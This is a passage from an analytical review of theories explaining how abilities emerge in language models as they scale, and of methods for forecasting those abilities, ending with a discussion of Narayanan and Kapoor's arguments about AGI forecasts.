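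The statement specifies an ability, a scale, the data and the uncertainty. If it didn't name an ability, it would be an ordinary scaling law. It has to specify the data because different families of models have acquired the same ability at different scales. Without the uncertainty, nobody could tell whether a failed prediction refuted the theory or resulted from an unlucky random seed.

Several existing theories give parts of a statement like this, mostly for small models or invented languages, but none gives a whole one for a commercial language model.

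### Small jumps in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain how loss can fall smoothly while some abilities appear suddenly. They made three assumptions:

1. What a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a method of adding numbers.
2. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first.
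3. The usefulness of quanta follows a power law. The kth most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is some positive number.

If α = 1, the most useful quantum helps with 61% of tokens, the second with 15% and the 50th with about 0.024%, or one token in 4,100. Suppose each token depends on one quantum, and the model's loss on that token is 3 before it learns the quantum and 1 afterwards.

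| Quanta learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need quantum 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.784 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.116 | 3 |
| 49 | 1.0246 | 3 |
| 50 | 1.0241 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.0121 | 1 |

The average loss falls smoothly towards 1. Going from 10 quanta to 100 cuts its distance from 1 about tenfold, as a power law requires. But on a test of quantum 50 alone, the model fails completely until it suddenly succeeds, and at that moment the average loss falls by only 0.0005.

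The model also gives minimum sizes for the network and its training text. If each quantum takes up 1,000 parameters and takes 100 examples to learn, a network needs about 50,000 parameters and about 411,000 tokens of training text to reach quantum 50.

Michaud and colleagues tested whether the mechanism can work by training networks on 500 small artificial tasks. Each input contained a label for the task and a string of 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether three of the bits included an odd or even number of ones. Each task used a different set of three bits, and the tasks' frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned the tasks abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell along a smooth curve. This shows that many abrupt gains can add up to a scaling law, but the researchers had designed the tasks to satisfy their assumptions.

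The evidence from real language is much weaker. It comes from Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. On some tokens, loss dropped sharply at one model size. On most, it fell at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to those tokens depending on several quanta. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because it lets the theory fit gradual improvements as well as sharp drops. They acknowledge that their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete, and that some sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

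They also tried to find the quanta by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouping tokens together if training on them would push the model's parameters in similar directions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. To match Pythia's scaling law, the group sizes should have fallen with a slope of −1.08 on a graph with logarithmic scales. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the agreement is loose.

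Published scaling laws provide another test of the theory. In its simplest version, if loss falls with parameters as a power law with exponent α, it should fall with data with the smaller exponent α/(α+1). Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated a parameter exponent of 0.34, which implies 0.25 for data, close to the 0.28 they measured. But when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit, they got about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, which contradicts the simplest version because the data exponent is larger.

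Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. That might work for knowing the capital of France, but it is much harder for finding a flaw in a proof, because nobody knows how to count the tokens a model would predict better if it could find flaws.

### Combining skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but most useful work needs several at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal worked out how fast a model should improve at combining skills.

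Arora and Goyal assume that understanding any short piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list. Their example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To know who "they" are, a reader must resolve a pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about demonstrations. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model has understood the sentence. If the model gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability, its loss on the question is 0.69, whereas a person's would be zero. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on such questions track the model's excess loss, the part above the lowest possible loss. Excess loss roughly halves with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

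The main result comes from considering texts in pairs. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and a version ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, makes them on 5%. If we join the texts in pairs, the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10% of the pairs, which was the smaller model's rate on single texts. But each pair uses twice as many skills as a single text, and since the skills are random, we can regroup them as random pairs of skills. The larger model is therefore at least as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase in size and data gives the same competence at groups of four skills, and another gives it at groups of eight.

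However, the mistakes could be concentrated in a few skills, so Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to calculate how concentrated they can be. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and each text uses eight skills, then at least 80% of skills must have an error rate of at most about 31%. With 16 skills per text, the limit falls to about 24%. This suggests that a model learns more from complex text than from simple text at the same loss.

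The theory bears on whether models only repeat what they have read. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens can have seen only a tiny fraction of these combinations, so if it is competent at most of them, it must be combining skills in new ways.

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts a rate of improvement, not a date when a capability will appear. It has no sharp threshold, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". They derived the rate from their assumptions and did not measure it in a series of trained models. Their guarantees cover only text like the training text, and they apply to most skills and combinations of skills, not all of them. The theorem is therefore of very little use for judging whether a model can combine knowledge of viruses with laboratory planning, because any particular combination could be an exception.

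### When scattered facts connect

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) derived a testable threshold. They call an ability emergent only if performance improves abruptly, several tasks improve together, and the model learns some structure in the data at that point that those tasks need. Learning grammar, for example, should help with every task that involves writing sentences.

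Researchers trained a small transformer on an invented language with 900 entities, such as "man" and "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". The entities and properties belonged to ten classes, and a sentence could give an entity only properties from its own class. The model had to write sentences freely, put scrambled sentences back in order, and write sentences containing given words.

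The model learned in three stages. After about 100 training steps, its sentences were grammatical. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling and at using given words. Much later, it began to learn which descriptions fitted which entities. By then it was right on 30% to 35% of descriptions. Memorising the pairs it had seen would have made it right on at most 20%, so it must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

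Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how scattered links join into a connected whole, suggests how. Suppose the training text shows that men walk, that men can be stoic and that lawyers walk. A chain then runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so a model could infer that lawyers can be stoic too. No chain leads from "lawyer" to "ring", which only telephones do. When the model has seen few pairs, the chains are short and most words remain unconnected. Past a certain number of pairs, one large cluster forms quite suddenly. For E entities and K properties, this happens at roughly

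pairs seen ≈ √(E × K)

With 100 entities and 400 properties, the threshold is about 200 of the 40,000 possible pairs. Quadrupling the number of properties only doubles the threshold.

Lubana and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would start improving rapidly at matching descriptions after a time proportional to the square root of the number of properties, and it did. But the time before it started improving rapidly at unscrambling was proportional to the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so with four times as many properties it took eight times as long. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent was close to 2. They have no explanation for this. Although they had designed the language themselves and their theory correctly predicted when the model would learn its underlying structure, the theory didn't correctly predict when the model would master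 a task that depends on that structure.

Their approach does improve the argument about scoring. If the right sum is 21, then 22 and 11 each have one digit that is off by one, so a score based on digits rates them equally, although 22 is clearly the better answer. A smooth score is therefore useful for tracking progress only if it fits the structure of the task, and choosing such a score requires some idea of what the model has to learn.

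### Learning where to look

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026) looks for that structure inside real language models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with their own learned numbers. For every token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights are its attention pattern. In a sparse pattern, most of the weight is on a few tokens.

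The researchers studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They recorded the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. Some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

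When the probability of the right token jumped, some heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and began to focus on specific positions. One attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Together, these two heads are enough to continue a sequence, because the model can find where the current number appeared before and copy what came next.

The researchers tested whether the attention patterns caused the improvement by using patching, which copies part of one model's internal activity into another. They ran the same input through the checkpoints just before and just after the jump, then replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention patterns with the later one's and changed nothing else. Patching the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. The method also worked for pattern completion and for identifying who receives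 something in a sentence with two names.

This is good evidence that the rest of the earlier model could already support the ability and that the attention patterns were limiting it. But checkpoints were only 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so patching brought the ability forward only slightly. Also, on a copying task, specifying which tokens a model attends to comes close to giving it the answer.

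Experiments on artificial tasks show what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Models learned this easily when rows were short, but made no progress in 10,000 training steps when rows had 512 cells. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the relevant cells, learning began after about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Increasing the number of possible rules did not delay the start of learning. In another task, each output depended on a subset of the input bits. With 16 bits, subsets of about half the bits were the hardest to learn. With 32 bits, models learned almost nothing except outputs that depended on one bit or on all 32.

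So abilities that require finding a few relevant places in a long text should tend to appear late. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't predict the scale at which a given ability will appear. The threshold also depends on the network's architecture, since a different one learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer. The language tasks were elementary and the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so nobody knows whether attention is also the bottleneck for tasks like writing software.

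### The order of learning

Even if the timing of each ability is partly random, the order in which many abilities appear might still be stable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints from four families of open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training.

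A task counted as learned when a model's accuracy first passed a fixed level. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81, even though the model families had different training data. A correlation of 1 means that two models learned the tasks in the same order, and 0 means that the orders were unrelated. Copying and simple pronoun resolution came first, followed by changing upper and lower case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

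The correlations may overstate this agreement. Tasks that a model never learned tied for last place, so tasks too hard for every model would have raised the correlations. The agreement was also much weaker when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed score. They reply that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task, which is a fair defence of the fixed score.

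In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both. Those three all involved giving a word's first letter. A model can't really learn to capitalise "running" before it can produce "running", so the exceptions probably show that a test of a simple skill can miss an ability the model already has.

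Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a task would change during training without using any scores from that task. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it answered into a list of numbers called a function vector. They then estimated the learning curve of a left-out task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. Across the models, the predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in the real curves. In one model, the figure was 99% for translating French to English and putting the result in capitals, but 51% for doing the same from English to French. When they used only simple tasks to predict tasks that combined them, the average error rose in every model, so knowing when a model learned the simple tasks is not enough to predict how well it will do a combination of them.

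The prediction also requires a model that can already do the task, because Liu and colleagues built the vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly. Researchers can therefore use the method to reconstruct when an ability developed, but not to forecast it. The stable order in which models learn tasks is more useful for forecasting, because a developer who knows one model's order can guess what the next will learn first.

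### Towards a general theory

In 2026 some researchers tried to replace these separate accounts with a general mathematical account. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats performance as a function of data, model size and training steps. By its definition, intelligence emerges if performance approaches a definite limit as all three grow indefinitely.

How a deep network behaves depends on its blocks, especially on how much each one can magnify a small difference between two inputs. If each of 100 blocks magnified the difference by 1.1, it would end up about 14,000 times larger, and the output would be unstable. If each block shrank it to 0.9 of its size, the difference would almost disappear. Shu and colleagues prove that, beyond some depth, no block may magnify differences, and the blocks must also become more and more alike. They conclude that designs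 like GPT-2 meet these conditions but designs like GPT-1 do not.

This could help engineers decide whether a design is worth enlarging, but it doesn't explain when capabilities appear. A network can approach its limit smoothly, with no jumps, and the conditions don't involve arithmetic, translation or any other specific ability. A limit at infinity also doesn't determine how a network behaves at 10²⁶ operations.

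The mathematical theory of scaling laws is incomplete. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reports that rigorous theory has recently advanced from linear regression to shallow networks that learn their own features. Deep networks, tasks that resemble language, and training on the same data several times, which developers increasingly do, remain open problems. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is beginning to take shape, but lists predicting scaling laws among ten directions for future work. Mathematicians can't yet derive the smooth average improvement of a real language model, so they are unlikely to derive the jumps in individual capabilities soon. *From Approximation to Emergence* is similarly cautious, arguing that each theoretical approach reveals a real mechanism but depends on its own assumptions.

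### Explaining and predicting

How much each theory can predict depends on what a forecaster has to know already.

| Theory | What the forecaster must know | What it then predicts | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | How often a skill helps to predict the training text | The scale at which a model learns it | Invented tasks, with a rough check on Pythia |
| Skill composition | The scale at which a model is good at single skills | How fast it improves at combinations | Proved from assumptions, rate not measured |
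| Percolation | The structure of the data, and the timing in one version of the language | How the timing shifts when the data change | One invented language |
| Sparse attention | Where the model has to look | Which abilities are harder to learn | Small Pythia models and invented tasks |
| Implicit curriculum | The order in which earlier models learned the tasks | The order in the next model | Open models up to 13 billion parameters |
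| Limit theory | How the network's blocks behave | Whether performance settles as the model grows | Designs like GPT |

The quantization model and the work on attention mostly explain jumps after they happen. Percolation comes closest to a predictive theory because its numerical prediction was correct, though only for part of what the model learned. The implicit curriculum, the order in which models acquire skills, also supports predictions about new models, but it is an observed regularity rather than a theory, and nobody has derived it from anything more basic.

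Almost all of these predictions require someone to name the ability first. The main exception is skill composition, which covers every combination of skills, including the vast majority that nobody has thought of. It implies that larger models will have many abilities no one has tested, but it can't identify any of them.

Lubana and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, measuring the structure underlying abilities instead of the abilities themselves. If many tasks depend on the same structure, researchers could test for it to anticipate when models will be able to do all of them, including tasks that nobody has written down. The heads that copy earlier text are one such structure, and Howe (2026) used a related component in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* to predict when one ability would appear in small models. But researchers already knew how that ability worked. Nobody has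 yet identified the structure to look for in long-term planning or original mathematics.

The experiments behind these theories also used training by prediction, while many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. A skill that is rare in internet text may be common in the problems a developer chooses for reinforcement learning, in which case its frequency in the text no longer determines when the model learns it. Arora and Goyal expect their framework to extend to other kinds of training data, but someone would first have to find the scaling law for training on that data.

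## How well capabilities have been predicted in advance

A forecast can be right without a theory behind it, because a measured trend may continue. Researchers have forecast the loss of larger models well. Their record is mixed for scores on tests that smaller models can partly do, and they have made few successful forecasts of the arrival of abilities that smaller models lack completely.

### Loss

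The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted this curve to their losses:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is the training computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss closely matched it. But OpenAI did not publish the amount of computation, so outsiders can't repeat the prediction. This was also a single forecast about one model, and a company has little reason to publish a forecast that failed.

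Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, investigated how small the models used to fit a scaling law can be. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with 268 million. The forecasts were accurate only after a very thorough search of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the size of the training steps. When they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

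Small models need this search because good settings for them are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tried four random combinations would miss that range 72% of the time with the smaller model and 27% of the time with the larger one. The smallest models would often look worse than they are, which would distort the curve.

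Even well-tuned small models support forecasts over only a limited range. The test models had about eight times as many parameters as the largest models used for fitting. Curves fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because their estimates of c, the loss floor, varied widely.

This affected a practical decision about where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. The now standard position did better at every size where the scaling laws were reliable. Extrapolating the curves to larger models predicted that the older position would eventually do better if each design had its own loss floor, but that the standard position would stay ahead if both had the same floor. It was impossible to tell from the small models which assumption was right.

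Lourie and colleagues also rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same text have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. So developers can choose between two designs by comparing losses, but they can't learn from a forecast of the loss what the chosen model will be able to do.

### Scores on known tests

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power law in computation. For example, if a small model passes 10% of the time, its value is −ln(0.1) = 2.3. If each tenfold increase in computation multiplies this value by 0.7, a model with 1,000 times the computation would have a value of 0.79, or a pass rate of about 45%.

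OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It based them on smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that every smaller model solves at least once in many attempts.

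OpenAI's report also describes a trend that reversed. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can recognise that a bet was sensible even though it lost, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do badly, but it did well. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common such surprises are. They took published results on 46 tasks and checked whether scores rose along a simple curve as pretraining loss fell. This happened on only 18 tasks, or 39%. The other 28 followed one of five patterns:

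| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but very unevenly |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then rises quickly along an S-shaped curve |

The text used to measure the loss can also change the forecast. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their losses on the same validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When the validation text came from C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models did, so RedPajama looked like the better choice. When the validation text was code in 100 programming languages, C4 looked better, even though the models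 and their CoQA scores were the same.

The 39% figure depends on the experiments as well as the tasks. On a test of common sense, scores moved up and down in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, perhaps partly because the two groups offered different numbers of answer options. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with better experiments, but a developer who has run only one set can't tell which.

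*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 40%. The first spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, so it answers correctly. The second gives 50% to one wrong option, so it answers incorrectly. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict the probability a model will give to each wrong option as well as the right one.

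### Predicting scores from other scores

Instead of training a series of models, researchers can use the many that already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so three combined measures captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself. They then predicted a model's score on a new task from these measures:

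score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three measures, the other letters are fitted numbers, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

In the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B, then used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger models, some trained with up to 75 times as much computation. The formula worked well on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. For two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues used a lower cutoff because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. They published their formulas in May 2024, checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and found that the predictions were still accurate. In a separate test, a formula fitted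 only to weaker models accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

This is strong evidence that some apparent jumps are steep but regular curves. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast them before the stronger models existed, because the formula needs those models' scores on the standard tests, which would also have to be forecast. When Ruan and colleagues used only training computation, which a developer knows in advance, the predictions were much worse. Their method is best for estimating how a finished model will do on a test that is expensive to run.

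### The best score a budget can buy

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how good a model developers can get with a given amount of pretraining computation. They used existing results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall on or below. With 10²⁴ operations, for example, the curves put the best realistic score at 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult competition maths.

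They fitted the curve to models from one period, usually three months long, and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models on or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of two points can be substantial, because a share of 96% means that twice as many models as expected beat the curve. The average error over all six tests was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored computation.

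On competition maths, the curve kept moving up. Using a related model, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best realistic score for a language model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. Training methods improved so much that a forecast of what a model of that size could ever do, based on the early maths results, would have been far too low.

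The tests from one period to the next also covered only amounts of computation that appeared in both periods. They show how long the relationship between computation and scores lasts, which is useful for planning, but not whether that relationship extends to much larger models.

### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the tokens in an expert's solution well. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* to get an earlier signal than test scores provide. They gave a model a written solution and measured how well it predicted each token, for example by checking whether the token was among the model's five most probable choices. They combined ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 possible indicators.

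They forecast accuracy using a single training run of the model OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted scores on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation.

The results varied a lot from test to test. The new method was the most accurate on five of the ten tests. On HellaSwag, which involves choosing a sensible ending to a passage, it was off by 0.3 points, while the forecast from loss was off by 9.4. But on a science test called OpenBookQA, the new method was off by 6.9 points, and the forecast from computation was almost exactly right. A developer wouldn't know in advance which method to trust for a particular test.

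The indicators were also good at comparing existing models. Across 18 models and six hard reasoning tests, rankings based on a combination of the indicators had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. Patel and colleagues chose the combination without using the tests on which they judged it. But they did not forecast future accuracy on hard reasoning tests or try the method on agents. The method also requires a person or a stronger model to write the solutions first.

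### Abilities that have not appeared yet

All these methods struggle when every available model scores at chance, because a flat line gives no hint of when it will rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information from such models. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, lets weaker models get above chance. The more examples the model receives, the weaker it can be. Their method has four steps:

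1. Take several versions of a small model, saved at different points in its training, that all score near chance.
2. Fine-tune copies of each on different numbers of examples, and find the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise for each number.
3. Fit a curve to show how this threshold moves as the number of examples falls.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt.

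The result is a forecast of the loss at which models can do the task without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They could predict the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on school maths problems, 2.3 times less on judging grammar and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. On the maths problems, one forecast between two successful ones failed, probably because of noise.

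A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold in pretraining loss. The best forecasts were much closer, but that margin would be very loose for larger models. Chinchilla would need about 30 times as much computation to lower its loss by 0.1, based on Hoffmann's original constants.

Snell and colleagues also predicted how large a Llama 2 model would have to be to start succeeding on APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of problems. They estimated about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no Llama 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters.

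The method is better than guessing because it can produce a forecast from models that appear to have no ability at all. But it forecasts only a short way ahead. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's forecast across a factor of 1,000 in compute, which covered programs that its smaller models could sometimes write. Snell's method also needs a test and often several hundred training examples, and the team warns that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

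### A warning from inside the network

Another way to predict a new ability is to watch for the parts of the network it depends on. Howe did this for copying repeated sequences, which depends on the two attention heads described in the previous section. The head that attends to the previous token forms first, so its appearance can signal that the ability may follow.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Models whose first attention head passed a set threshold earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. This gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training time before a model learned to copy.

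A rule based on the model's loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead, when the model was already learning to copy. A forecast therefore has to be judged by how early it comes as well as how well it ranks the runs.

The 30 runs didn't vary much, so always guessing the midpoint, 6,525 steps, would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe's rule was more precise. It predicted a 300-step window for each run, and all 15 runs held back for checking fell inside their windows.

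Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new runs. With a wider network and less repetition in the text, the rule was right on all 10 runs, and with a different artificial language it was right on 9 of 10. However, halving the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportion, since the ability usually appeared after about 1.19 times as many training steps as the warning. This version was right on all five runs in a further blind test with a new learning rate.

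The most useful test was designed to make the rule fail. In the original language, looking at the previous token helped mainly with copying. Howe built another language in which this also helped with ordinary predictions, then trained 10 models in conditions where they could not learn to copy. The first head formed anyway, and the rule gave a false alarm on all 10 runs. Howe repaired the rule by also requiring an early, partial sign of copying in the model's behaviour. The combined rule gave no false alarms on those runs, and a median warning of 1,900 steps on runs where the model learned to copy.

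This shows why the method needs a named ability whose precursor researchers already understand. Howe could not have known which of the network's many measurements to watch without knowing how copying works. Even that knowledge did not prevent a mistake in the first rule, which counted a part that copying needs as evidence that copying would develop.

Measuring the precursor's rate of false alarms requires training runs in which the ability never appears. Such runs take little compute with two-layer networks, but a company that trains one enormous model at a time has none. If the same proportion held for a large model that gained an ability after 100 days of training, the warning would come on about day 84, long after the company had decided to train the model.

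### From single abilities to general intelligence

None of these studies forecasts anything as broad as general intelligence. The first measure in Ruan and colleagues' analysis comes closest, as it captured most of the differences between models. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with newer models and different tests, and only their first measure clearly rose with pretraining computation. It may therefore be possible to forecast a kind of general test-taking ability from scale.

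This would be valuable, but it is well short of AGI. Both groups built their measures from written tests with short, checkable answers. These measures can't include an ability that none of the tests requires, such as long-term memory storage, which is part of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

Forecasts of abilities that models don't yet have also don't reach very far. The best result from fine-tuning reached 4.3 times ahead in computation. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than a third of the hundredfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Researchers could chain forecasts, using data from each new model to predict the next, but they would then learn little about a distant model until its immediate predecessor existed.

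AI performance on paid work is now easier to forecast in one respect, because the best agents no longer score near zero on the Remote Labor Index. If a developer kept the same training method and changed only the amount of computation, a curve fitted to several models' scores might give a reasonable estimate of the next model's score. But developers were also changing their training methods while the best score rose, as they did during the rise in maths scores that Zhang and colleagues measured. A forecast of when AI will do most paid work would also have to predict changes in training methods, which none of the forecasting methods described here can do.

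## How much a forecast is worth without a theory of emergence

Researchers can forecast a missing ability only a short way ahead, yet people still publish dates for AGI. One objection, if it works, counts against nearly all of those dates at once:

1. An AGI needs abilities that today's models lack.
2. Forecasters expect those abilities to emerge as developers scale the models.
3. Nobody has a theory that predicts which abilities will emerge, or when.
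4. So the forecasts deserve little weight.

Today's models clearly lack some of the abilities needed for general intelligence, such as long-term memory, and the theories described earlier can't predict when those will appear. But some forecasts don't depend on emergence in the way the objection assumes, and it isn't obvious how much the lack of a theory matters.

### Narayanan and Kapoor, then and now

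The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *AI scaling myths*, a 2024 essay on their blog AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, whereas users care about what the model can do, and that "emergence is not governed by any law-like behavior". They also suggested that if language models learn only the tasks in their training data, new abilities will stop appearing once more data adds no new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

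Part of their evidence was that language models did badly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks. The best models no longer do, as Fable's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games shows. But developers had changed their training methods by then, so the score doesn't refute a claim about scaling alone.

A bigger problem is that "virtually no chance" is itself a confident forecast. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor call it "anyone's guess" which abilities will emerge with the next tenfold increase in scale. If so, nobody can rule out that the missing abilities will emerge. Their confidence has to come from the claim about training data, and they described the evidence for that claim as incomplete.

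Their current view relies much less on the missing theory. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. He argued that AI's effects will follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

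Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system counts as a strong AGI depends on its environment as well as the system, as they explained in a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with forecasters who expect much faster change. Developers would therefore need to build it through a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. A summary of the statement, listed under Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, includes a forecast that models will reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, called some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds.

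This is a better argument than the one from 2024 because it gives a reason progress would slow down. A model can attempt a million programming problems overnight, but it would have to wait years to learn whether a five-year business plan worked. The expectation about 2029 is also a forecast of which abilities will still be missing, made without a theory of emergence. I think most readers would grant that it deserves some weight, and if it does, forecasts on the other side might too.

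### What the forecasts rest on

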